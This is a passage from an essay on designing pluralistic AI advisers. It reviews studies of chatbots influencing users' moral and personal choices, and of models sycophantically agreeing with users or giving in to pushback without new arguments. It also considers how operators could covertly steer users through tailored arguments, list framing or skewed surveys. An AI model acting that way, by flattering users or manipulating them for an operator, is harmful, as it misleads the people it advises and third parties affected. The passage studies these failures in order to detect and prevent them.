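Preferences changed when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks. They chose no adviser 12% of the time for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on their behalf. Among those who chose one, the balance moved 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only their reasons toward the one that also recommended their favored option. People may more readily accept disagreement from an adviser they can overrule than from one that acts for them. The tasks also differed in other ways, so control alone may not explain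 the change.

None of these studies asked people in several countries to choose among a range of views, a recommendation and a reply from within their own framework. Even if one had, national averages might not help much. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* found that in all five countries it studied, substantial numbers of people preferred replies from each part of its map of cultural values. If preferences about the form of advice vary as much, a default for each country would still give many people a form they didn't want.

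## Manipulation: how each design can be used to influence people

An adviser can only manipulate people if its advice changes what they think or do. An early experiment suggested that chatbots could do this easily. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. They then showed one of the answers to Americans who had to judge a trolley dilemma. When saving the five meant pushing a stranger off a bridge, most people sided with whichever answer they had read. Telling them that a chatbot had written the advice made little difference, and 80% thought they would have judged the same way without it. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 recruits who could later say who had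 advised them and what the advice was, so it probably overstates the effect on inattentive readers. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, though not on every decision.

Later studies used live conversations. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those it had advised said they had followed the advice, with similar rates for high-stakes and trivial advice. But 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also reported following advice, so the way people answer such questions may account for much of the 75.6%.

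Advice had no statistically significant effect on donations in an experiment with real money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. Participants gave £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice. ChatGPT probably had little effect because it hardly pushed participants. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave everything to the charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

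A model instructed to persuade may influence people more. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, secretly told a chatbot to shift people's ratings of immoral acts on a nine-point scale. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Only 53 people took part. The chatbot also always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Ratings for the control scenarios started near the middle, so they had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule out drift as the explanation, but the result needs repeating with more people.

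### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. An adviser would manipulate the user with the job offer by inventing a rival candidate to get them to sign tonight. Changing someone's mind is often legitimate, for example when the adviser supplies a relevant fact such as "Your parents' nearest hospital is two hours away."

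Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that online manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers inappropriate, which can be done openly. Telling someone "If you go, your mother will know you never loved her" is open pressure, and it is manipulative if the speaker thinks the guilt is undeserved. Noggle's account seems better for AI advice, because an AI adviser could put the same pressure on a user who sees exactly what it is doing.

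The same harmful influence can be accidental or deliberate. A model may learn to flatter users although nobody at the company planned it. A recruitment agency that earns a fee for each worker it sends abroad might instruct its assistant to get users to accept job offers. Q's government, worried about emigration, might order assistants to persuade young people not to leave. A user may be unable to tell these cases apart, but they call for different remedies. Better training can reduce flattery, but it won't stop an agency whose instructions the model follows correctly.

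### Sycophancy and steerable advice

Steerable pluralism is especially exposed to sycophancy. Models learn to agree with users because raters like replies that take their side, and the reward model learns this preference. Training can greatly amplify even a slight preference. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeable reply, a model trained according to the idealized formula of Slocum and colleagues, with β at 0.1, gives that reply 88% of the time.

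Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models told the poster they had not behaved badly in 51% of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, people who used the sycophantic model were about one point surer that they had been right and about half a point less willing to make amends. The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is a serious fault in advice about parents.

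Reddit users are unusually argumentative, so they may not be a fair standard. But in the donation study, models also affirmed users' plans more often than ordinary human advisers did, in 87% of chats compared with 47%.

A steered adviser accepts the user's values but can still question the user's conclusion, which a sycophantic adviser would simply accept. Suppose a user believes that grown children owe their parents daily company but plans to take a job that would prevent it. An adviser that steers faithfully would point out the conflict, whereas a sycophantic one would say that the parents will surely understand.

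In practice a model can easily slide from one to the other. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) tested this with conversations in which the user sends two messages. The user first asks for guidance and states a view that involves values. Whatever the model replies, the user then insists on a stronger version of that view or complains, without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user in 73.2% of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81.4% of 100. When Claude changed its position, annotators judged that it had a good reason in 18.4% of cases and had simply given in to the user in 49.1%. The two models gave in most on interpersonal and professional questions, and the job question is both.

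The test exaggerates the problem somewhat. Real users don't always push back, a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and the annotators were told to count ambiguous cases as giving in. Still, in many of these conversations the model clearly switched from disagreeing to agreeing, although the user had given it no reason to.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that sycophancy can undermine all three designs, because a model's replies can look diverse across many users while each user hears only agreement. In the job question, if everyone in P tells the assistant which way they lean and it agrees with each of them, its recommendations split 50/30/20. That split matches P exactly, so an auditor could be misled into giving the assistant a perfect distributional score when it is only flattering each user. An Overton adviser might list three views in its first reply and drop two of them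 when the user objects.

Users are unlikely to complain about sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In the donation study, people judged an adviser less manipulative the more it agreed with them, whether it was a person or a model. Developers can reduce the problem, but a company that measures success by how often people return has little reason to try. Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" makes it more critical (Stanford University, 2026).

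### Whether tailored arguments persuade better

An operator can also use what steering reveals about a user to persuade them of a conclusion chosen in advance. People have worried about this kind of microtargeting since long before chatbots, and the evidence on it conflicts.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 ten-minute debates on American political and social issues. Each of the 900 participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and in half the debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher when they faced GPT-4 with this information than when they faced a human without it. GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than humans when it lacked the information.

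Even so, the study can't rule out either a large benefit from personalization or none. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a 48.7% increase in the odds when GPT-4 had personal information, compared with GPT-4 without it, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The original article had miscalculated this comparison and concluded that personal information made the difference.

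In a far larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Telling a model about the person, or training it on such information, added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no form of personalization added more than 1 point. Asking for facts and evidence helped much more. That prompt shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Over a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

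Newer studies mostly agree that personalization adds little, though with exceptions:

- In the British advice study, GPT-4o's access to personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Across a million users, that would be 41,000 more people.
- Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people the same arguments against an expert recommendation, sometimes explained through their own job or hobbies. The plain, neutral version was the most persuasive. In every version, more than half of the people who had accepted the experts' recommendation went on to reject it.
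- *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one of two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong person consistently did worse than generic ones.

The last result suggests that an operator who relies on crude culture labels will often weaken its own message. But most of these studies took place within one country, and none tested arguments tailored to people from several cultures. On present evidence, the greater danger is an adviser that argues fluently for a fixed goal and presents many apparent facts, which it can do without knowing where the user comes from.

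### Arguing in the user's own values

Moral reframing is the form of tailoring closest to steerable pluralism. The persuader keeps the conclusion fixed and argues for it from the listener's values. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) presents it as a way to communicate across political divides, because liberals and conservatives tend to argue from moral concerns the other side doesn't share. For example, an American liberal might defend same-sex marriage to a conservative by describing gay couples as loyal and patriotic. The recruitment agency could similarly tell users from P that they owe it to themselves to go, and users from Q that sending money home is how a grown child looks after parents.

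The technique sometimes works. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* calls the results of one early set of experiments mixed, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models instructed to reframe persuaded people less than models instructed only to be persuasive. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock*, research by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral and economic arguments for new technologies were about equally persuasive, but moral ones could make people less willing to compromise. If that applies to the job question, an adviser that presents it as a matter of duty or freedom might make users less willing to negotiate a delay.

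In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use moral reframing, and those who objected did so out of concern for their integrity. A company that automates the technique removes this check, because no employee has to make, face to face, an argument they don't believe.

But arguing from values one doesn't share can be respectful. John Rawls called it "reasoning from conjecture" and thought citizens could do it honestly if they said openly that they didn't hold the premises and were only trying to show what followed from them. A Catholic nurse who explains to a Muslim patient why Islamic scholars allow the sick not to fast is doing this, and the patient can check what she says with an imam.

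The agency's message fails by this standard. If the user has said that parents need daily company, "Sending money home is how you look after them" replaces that value with one that supports the agency's conclusion. The message also leaves out any reasons against going that the user's own tradition might contain. The agency doesn't mention that it gives everyone the same recommendation or that it earns a fee. If users would feel tricked when they learned these things, the message probably depended on their not knowing.

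Tailoring the framing of a fixed conclusion isn't always manipulative. A health service can recommend the measles vaccine to everyone and explain it to one parent as protecting the child and to another as a duty to neighbors, because the evidence for the vaccine doesn't depend on the parent's values. The right answer to the job question does depend on the user's values, so an auditor can test an adviser by giving it many different value profiles, including one that puts daily care above everything else. If the adviser recommends going every time, its replies may mention the user's values, but those values don't affect the recommendation. Pourdavood's audit, in which the advice barely changed with the country, can't show whether this is happening, because it varied the country label and not the user's values.

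### Who controls the list of views

Whoever writes an Overton adviser's list of views can influence the user's choice, even though the adviser doesn't argue for a conclusion. Political scientists call this agenda control, the power to decide which options people consider and in what order. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out that a chatbot merges its sources into one account, so what it leaves out is harder to inspect than the ranking of search results.

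The most obvious way to influence users is to change the threshold for including a view. A recruitment agency that needs workers immediately could set it at 25%, which removes "negotiate a delay," and defend this as a way to keep the list short.

The operator can also change how much space each view gets, without changing the threshold, by splitting one view into several. Suppose that of the 60% of people in Q who would stay, a third give duty as their reason, a third their parents' health and a third their own happiness. Each reason has 20% support in Q, so a government could present them as three separate views. Staying then takes up three paragraphs out of five, even though everything in the answer can be accurate.

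Order probably has some effect too. In a 1998 study of elections in Ohio, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick found that candidates gained an average of about 2.5 percentage points from being listed first on the ballot. Someone who has thought for weeks about a job offer should be harder to sway than a voter who doesn't recognize the names. An adviser can address order by shuffling the list for each user, but wording is harder to address. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people like a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. "Nine in ten people who move abroad stay close to their parents" and "one in ten people who move abroad drift away from their parents" could describe the same survey, but would probably leave users with different impressions.

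An operator could even add one view to make another more appealing. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed that people choose an option more often when the list also includes a clearly worse version of it. For example, "stay" looks moderate next to "quit your present job too and move in with your parents." The extra option makes the answer look more pluralistic, and a test that measures only coverage wouldn't penalize it.

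### The pressure of a reported majority

A distributional adviser that reports the shares of opinion can influence people just by telling them what others think. Psychologists call information about what most people do a descriptive norm, and some of the best-tested evidence of its effects comes from household energy use. Hunt Allcott reported in 2011 on experiments covering about 600,000 American households, in which a company mailed people letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbors'. Average use fell by about 2%, though the letters also contained energy-saving tips, which may explain part of the drop. In a smaller 2007 study, Wesley Schultz and colleagues found that households already using less than average increased their use when they learned the average. An approving smiley face next to the figure prevented this.

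If the same is true of opinions, telling users that "60% of people in Q would stay" will move some of the other 40% toward staying, even if the figure is accurate. Reporting such a figure becomes manipulative when the adviser presents popularity as proof of what is right, or picks the population that supports its goal. For example, the recruitment agency could tell a user from Q that half of people in P would take the job.

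An accurate statistic can also correct people's mistaken beliefs about their neighbors. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Correcting the mistake made them more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later more of the wives had applied for jobs. An adviser that reported what people assumed about each other, rather than what they themselves thought, would have reinforced the mistake.

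Anyone who controls the survey can skew the result without falsifying any answers. Suppose half the people in Q are over 45 and half are younger.

| | Take the job | Stay | Negotiate a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 45 | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| 45 and under | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| All of Q | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Survey in which nine in ten respondents are over 45 | 12% | 72% | 16% |

A ministry that surveys people by landline might produce the result in the last row, by accident or on purpose. People may also hide unpopular opinions from a government interviewer, and publishing the survey results could make them even more cautious.

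### Who could exploit each design

The designs differ in who has the best opportunity to misuse them and in how likely anyone is to find out.

| Design | Who could exploit it | Could the user notice? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable | An operator with hidden instructions, or whoever defines "Q's values" | Rarely, because the reply fits what the user already believes | Yes, by varying the stated values, but not if the adviser relies on private memory |
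| Overton | Whoever sets the threshold, grouping, wording and order | In part, since users can see the views on the list but not the missing ones | Yes, because everyone gets the same list and auditors can compare it with an independent survey |
| Distributional, reporting shares | Whoever runs or selects the survey | Only if the reply names its source and other figures exist | Yes, if the survey's data and methods are public |
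| Distributional, drawing an answer | Anyone who can alter the odds | No, because one answer says nothing about the odds | Yes, with many repeated questions |

Individual users are least able to detect interference when the system draws answers at random. If Q's government raised the chance of "stay" from 60% to 65%, every user would still get a reply that people in Q commonly give. An auditor would need about 740 replies to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change, which is easy for a researcher with access to the system but impossible for a user.

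Steering is probably the most dangerous design overall, because the reply sounds like the user's own conscience and nobody else may ever see it. An Overton list is easier to police because it is public, so critics from both P and Q can object to what it leaves out. That protection disappears if the operator uses local windows or adjusts the list to each user.

Disclosing that the adviser was a machine didn't put Krügel and colleagues' participants on their guard, but disclosing an adviser's agenda might make users more cautious. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. A useful notice for the agency's assistant would therefore be "We earn a fee if you take this job."

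### When advice changes the values it is measured against

Most of these audits compare an adviser with a survey of what people think. But advice can change those opinions, and the changed opinions then become the target in the next survey. Kanwal and Tran argue that AI alignment has mostly treated preferences as fixed, although people form them partly by acting, using tools and even answering questions about them.

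The ministry's skewed survey shows how this can get out of hand. Let s be the share of people in Q who would stay, and suppose that the survey always overstates it by b. The adviser draws its answers from the survey, and each year a share a of the population adopts whatever it recommends. Next year's share is

(1 − a) · s + a · (s + b) = s + a · b.

If a is 10% and b is 12 percentage points, support for staying rises by 1.2 points every year. After ten years it has risen from 60% to 72%, and the survey shows 84%. An auditor who compares the adviser with the latest survey finds a perfect match each time. If the developer had kept using the first survey, support would have reached only 68% after ten years and could never have passed 72%.

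The other designs have similar problems. At the same rate of adoption, an adviser steered to Q's majority view raises support for staying from 60% to 86% in ten years, so it appears to have become far more accurate. Suppose an Overton adviser with a 25% threshold leaves out "negotiate a delay," which has 20% support, and each year one in ten of those who still hold that view switch to one on the list. Support falls below 15% in three years, so the view would not qualify even if the developer then lowered the threshold to 15%.

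Something similar can happen to one person. A user who is torn about the job follows the assistant's advice to stay. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when they were unsure beforehand. The assistant records "puts parents first" in the user's profile and tailors its next advice to that. The profile is now accurate, partly because the assistant's earlier advice changed what the user values.

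Some of this change is welcome. People revise their values for good reasons, and a developer who never updated the target would hold them to opinions they had given up. Kanwal and Tran suggest judging changes partly by whether people endorse them on reflection. That would help, but many participants in Krügel and colleagues' study didn't recognize that the advice had influenced them, so people might also endorse a change without knowing where it came from.

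Developers could also compare an adviser's users with similar people who don't use it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days, with the model personalized for some of them. Several changes, including how close people felt to the AI, came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization, so an adviser that knows nothing about its users needs monitoring too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became nearly as inclined to ask an AI for advice as to ask close friends and family. Such comparisons will get harder to make as assistants spread, because the people in Q who never use one will still hear its advice from relatives who do.

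## Combining the three designs in one adviser

One adviser can combine all three designs. It can show everyone a range of reasonable answers, report what share of people hold each, and recommend one when a user asks for a recommendation or names the values it should follow. Reporting the shares instead of drawing answers at random removes the conflict that Sorensen and colleagues expected between Overton and distributional pluralism, and it also suits individual users better.

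### The order of the layers

If the adviser first guesses that a user comes from Q and then builds the window from opinion in Q with a 25% threshold, only "stay" is left, so the user's own values can't affect which answer the adviser gives. If the adviser builds the window first, from every answer with at least 15% support in either population, all three answers remain. It can then use the user's stated values to decide which answer to put first and how to explain it.

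Ordering the views is a milder form of steering than recommending one. When the assistant asked users what they owed their parents, it could match 68.5% of them with their view. If the assistant uses the answer only to order the list, the other 31.5% still find their view further down.

A support threshold is the wrong tool for limiting which perspectives users can request, though a developer could use the window that way. Suppose 2% of people in Q belong to a religious community that takes such decisions to an elder. The adviser can reasonably leave this answer off a general list, but it should still explain it to a member who asks what their tradition advises, because the answer harms nobody. A developer would do better to use a support threshold to decide which views the adviser raises unprompted, and a separate safety limit to decide which ones it won't help with, whoever asks.

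A developer who samples from filtered opinion has to rescale the remaining shares to total 100%, but an adviser that reports opinion must not. In the case of the husband whose wife has a job offer abroad, dropping "forbid her to go" raised "move with her" from 35% of all answers to 58% of the remaining ones, but it would be false to tell him that 58% of people would move.

### Systems that attempt all three

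Wu and Bodhwani give Modular Pluralism and VITAL as examples of work that pursues more than one objective. In Modular Pluralism, which Shangbin Feng and colleagues published in 2024, each community's small model, trained on text from that community, comments on the user's question. The large model then uses the comments differently in each mode:

- For an Overton reply, it merges the comments into one answer.
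- For a steered reply, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and answers from that.
- For a distributional reply, it estimates how likely each answer is given each comment, then averages the estimates.

The last step can be written as

P(y | x) = Σ wᵢ · P(y | x, cᵢ),

where x is the question, y an answer, cᵢ the comment from community i, and wᵢ that community's weight.

The large model needs no retraining, so the method works even with commercial models whose internals are secret. A developer can add a missing community by training one more small model. Feng and colleagues reported improvements in all three modes across six large models. But their main community models were trained on American news and social media, divided by political leaning, and those divisions are quite different from a disagreement about filial duty.

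The averaging step can also lose views that are a minority everywhere. Suppose P's model comments "take the job" and Q's comments "stay," and the large model puts 90% on the answer it has read and 5% on each of the other two (these probabilities are invented). Averaging with equal weights gives 47.5% for "take the job," 47.5% for "stay" and 5% for "negotiate a delay." The real pool divides 35/45/20, so "negotiate a delay" gets only a quarter of its real share, although a fifth of people in each community hold that view. Several comments from each community would reduce the problem.

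VITAL, which Anudeex Shetty and colleagues published in 2025, tests all three modes on health, where decisions often mix medical facts with religious or family obligations. It contains about 13,100 value-laden situations and 5,400 multiple-choice questions. Shetty and colleagues tried existing methods, including Modular Pluralism, on eight models and found that the methods fell short of accommodating the diversity of people's health beliefs. Modular Pluralism's communities were chosen for political disagreement, so they were probably a poor fit for questions such as whether to accept a blood transfusion.

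EthosAgents, a later system from the same group, replaces the fixed communities with perspectives that a model simulates for each situation. For a transfusion, these might include the perspectives of a doctor, a relative and a religious leader. The group reported better results in all three modes on seven models. This approach takes fewer resources and is more flexible than training a model for each community, but the model generates the religious leader's views from whatever it associates with religious leaders. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population.

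The review also shows that much of the combination remains unproven. It classifies both Modular Pluralism and VITAL as evidence on steering toward subgroups and matching countries' opinions, but neither as a test of Overton pluralism against the views of a defined human population.

### What developers instruct their models to do

Commercial developers have written rules that already mix the designs. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

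OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity the default on contested questions. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a perspective, but according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not choose one based on a guess about what people want to hear. This allows steerable pluralism on request but rules out the sycophantic version. The default is harder to classify, since a model could answer the job question "objectively" by laying out three views or by giving one bland answer.

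Another rule is closer to Overton pluralism. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions, the model should briefly show the important trade-offs when several approaches are reasonable and the user would probably want to compare them. None of these rules requires the model to match how a population's opinions divide.

The Spec also sorts its principles into five levels. No instruction in a conversation can override the "Root" level. Only OpenAI sets the "System" level, developers can change the "Developer" level, and users can explicitly switch off a "User" principle. A "Guideline" gives way when the context makes clear that it should. OpenAI wants as many instructions as possible at this level, to leave users the most discretion and avoid being overprotective.

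The new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec separates what users have said from what the model has guessed. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference the model has inferred may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, and that a one-time request shouldn't become a permanent preference. The model must also answer fully and accurately when users ask how it used personal context. If assistants followed these rules, a user from Q could ask, "Did you say that because of where I live?" and get a true answer.

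日本時事新聞 describes an example from the Spec in which a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. In the approved reply, the assistant asks whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Ordering the cake without comment would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give that request too much weight. The same approach would suit someone whose saved profile includes "puts parents first" and who now wants help accepting the job abroad.

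*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism, which warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." According to the passage, the model may raise considerations that help users reflect but shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. The adviser may therefore add a sentence about the other side, but not steer someone toward the values it expects them to reach later.

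On cultural context, the Spec tells the model to follow the setting's social and professional norms, and to consider the people who appear in a task or depend on its results as well as the user. These two instructions are compatible in most offices but can conflict in a family.

Anthropic's current constitution asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, and generally not to volunteer its own opinion on hot-button issues of this kind. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. The first instruction is close to Overton pluralism, and the second makes an exception for questions with clear evidence. The constitution also asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, which leans toward steerable pluralism without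 specifying a method. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as setting out principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue.

Neither document is evidence of what users receive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Which parts of a reply should vary

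Both companies' rules suggest the same way of dividing the work among the designs, and this division is the most persuasive argument for combining them. A reply to the job question contains several kinds of statement, and there are different reasons for each to vary between users. Everyone in the same legal position should get the same visa rules, and everyone should get the same warnings about recruiters who cheat workers. Tone and idiom can follow the user's preference. The part about what a grown child owes their parents should present the range of views, or follow the user's values if they ask for that.

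For the job question, a combined adviser that knows nothing about the user could reply:

> Whatever you decide, I'd advise against handing your passport to a recruiter. People mostly give one of three answers. Staying makes most sense if your parents need daily help and nobody else lives nearby. Going looks better if they are well and the offer won't come again. You could also ask for a delay, so it's worth calling the employer to find out if they would hold the post. In surveys, 60% of people in Q would stay, 20% would go and 20% would ask for a delay. In P, the figures were 30%, 50% and 20%. I can recommend one if you'd like. If so, do you feel you owe it to your parents to live near them?

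The warning is the same for everyone. The three answers are the Overton part, the survey figures are the distributional part, and the closing offer lets the user steer. If someone replies, "Yes, and I couldn't forgive myself if I left," the adviser recommends staying and helps them tell the employer. The Spec also has a rule that applies when a user only wants help with a letter to the employer. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model should not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

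The sample has a flaw that most people in P might not notice. It says staying makes most sense if the parents need help, but many people in Q would say that children belong near their parents even if the parents need no help. The condition looks neutral but reflects P's idea of duty. Adding "or if you think children should live near their parents in any case" fixes this sentence, but to find similar flaws, a developer would have to show drafts to people who hold each view.

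This division of labor requires somebody to sort statements into facts, safety, style and values, and people disagree about the sorting. For example, whether a parent "needs" a child nearby is partly a medical question and partly a moral one. The division still narrows the dispute, because people in P and Q can agree on the visa rules without settling what children owe their parents.

### When the user's tradition makes demands on someone else

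The job question is fairly easy because the decision mainly affects the user's own life. Suppose another user from Q writes, "I'm taking the job. In our tradition the youngest daughter looks after the parents. How do I get my sister to leave her nursing course and move home?" Suppose 55% of people in Q agree with him that this is the youngest daughter's duty. He has stated his framework clearly and hasn't asked for other views.

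Each design handles this badly on its own. An adviser that steers to the brother's tradition helps him persuade his sister. An Overton adviser shows several views to the brother, but the sister is the one who would give up the course. A distributional adviser that reports that 55% of people in Q agree gives him an argument to use against her, even though few of the people surveyed are youngest daughters.

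LaCroix (2026) explains in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* why better steering can't solve this. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts, and LaCroix extends the term to everyone an AI system affects. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense of others. An adviser with an exact model of the brother's values would fail the sister in this way.

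*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an order for handling such cases. Hard limits such as safety, law and privacy come first. Next, if the model lacks information it needs, it asks, declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. It deals with disagreement about values last, by preserving several positions, personalizing to a legitimate context or letting the people involved take part in the decision. In the paper, legitimate stakeholders include groups whose welfare or rights a decision materially affects, so the sister counts even though she isn't in the conversation.

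The limits come first because a single combined score lets a gain on one value hide a serious loss on another. For example, a developer might score replies from 0 to 10 on how well they fit the user and how well they treat the sister, weighting the first score 0.7 and the second 0.3.

| | Fit with the user | Treatment of the sister | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help him pressure her | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
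| Help him ask her | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |

The adviser chooses the first reply. If the developer instead rejects any reply that scores below 5 for the sister, only the second remains, however well the first fits the user.

Following this order, the adviser refuses to help the brother lie about their mother's health or stop paying his sister's fees to force her home. It asks him whether he has talked to her and what care the parents need. It can then answer from within his tradition, which may also expect an older brother to pay for care or consult his sister before deciding. It can also help him write a message that asks her honestly and makes clear she can say no.

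Traditions often contain such resources, though their members may argue about them, as Narayan pointed out. One of the Collective Intelligence Project's test scenarios describes a mosque in Kerala, India, that shelters domestic violence survivors of all religions. The imam and congregation support this work, while some conservative Muslims call it un-Islamic. The project proposes judging replies partly on how they put survivors' well-being first within their cultural context.

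The message to the sister also raises a privacy problem. According to KIberblick, a model following the Model Spec should keep what a user says in private out of messages to other people. In its example, a woman has told the model she is pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. If the brother has already signed the contract abroad, the adviser shouldn't add that to his message without asking him. But it also shouldn't write "nothing is decided yet," because his sister would base her answer on a falsehood. It could tell him that she needs to know and let him decide how to say it.

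A defender of the tradition could object that the adviser has taken P's side after all. The adviser treats the nursing course as the sister's to give up, which assumes the point in dispute, that her life belongs to her before it belongs to the family. The parents in the original job question also lose something if their child leaves, yet the adviser never insisted on asking them.

The objection is partly right, because a rule that protects third parties isn't neutral between these views of the family. But the two cases differ. The first user is withholding their own company, while the brother wants to decide how his sister spends the next ten years. The rule is also less restrictive than the objection suggests. The sister may share the tradition and agree to come home, and the rule only stops the adviser from treating her brother's account of the tradition as her consent.

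The written rules give limited guidance here. "Follow the relevant social norms" favors the brother if the norm in Q is that youngest daughters come home, while "consider the people affected" favors the sister. This case is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### Checking that the layers work together

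A layered adviser can fail in more places. Suppose it has to apply the limits, ask when it should, show a fair range and steer faithfully. If it does each of these 90% of the time, independently, it gets all four right only 66% of the time. Each layer also needs its own evidence, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, because good coverage does not show that the adviser steers faithfully, and neither shows that the reported shares are accurate.

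Tests that score a single reply can miss these failures. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 replies recognized the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2% counting partial successes. A failing reply could seem sensible and mainstream while merging the positions of people who disagreed.

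The prompts are synthetic, and Bao and colleagues present the results as a demonstration, not as a ranking of models or an estimate of how often real conversations go wrong. Still, the pilot suggests a practical way to test the brother's case. An evaluator can check whether the adviser noticed the sister, asked about her wishes and left her able to refuse, even when evaluators from P and Q disagree about who should look after the parents. The evaluator could also submit the case from the sister's side. If the adviser tells him that she ought to come home and tells her that she is free to stay, it is agreeing with whoever asks and not helping them settle the matter together.
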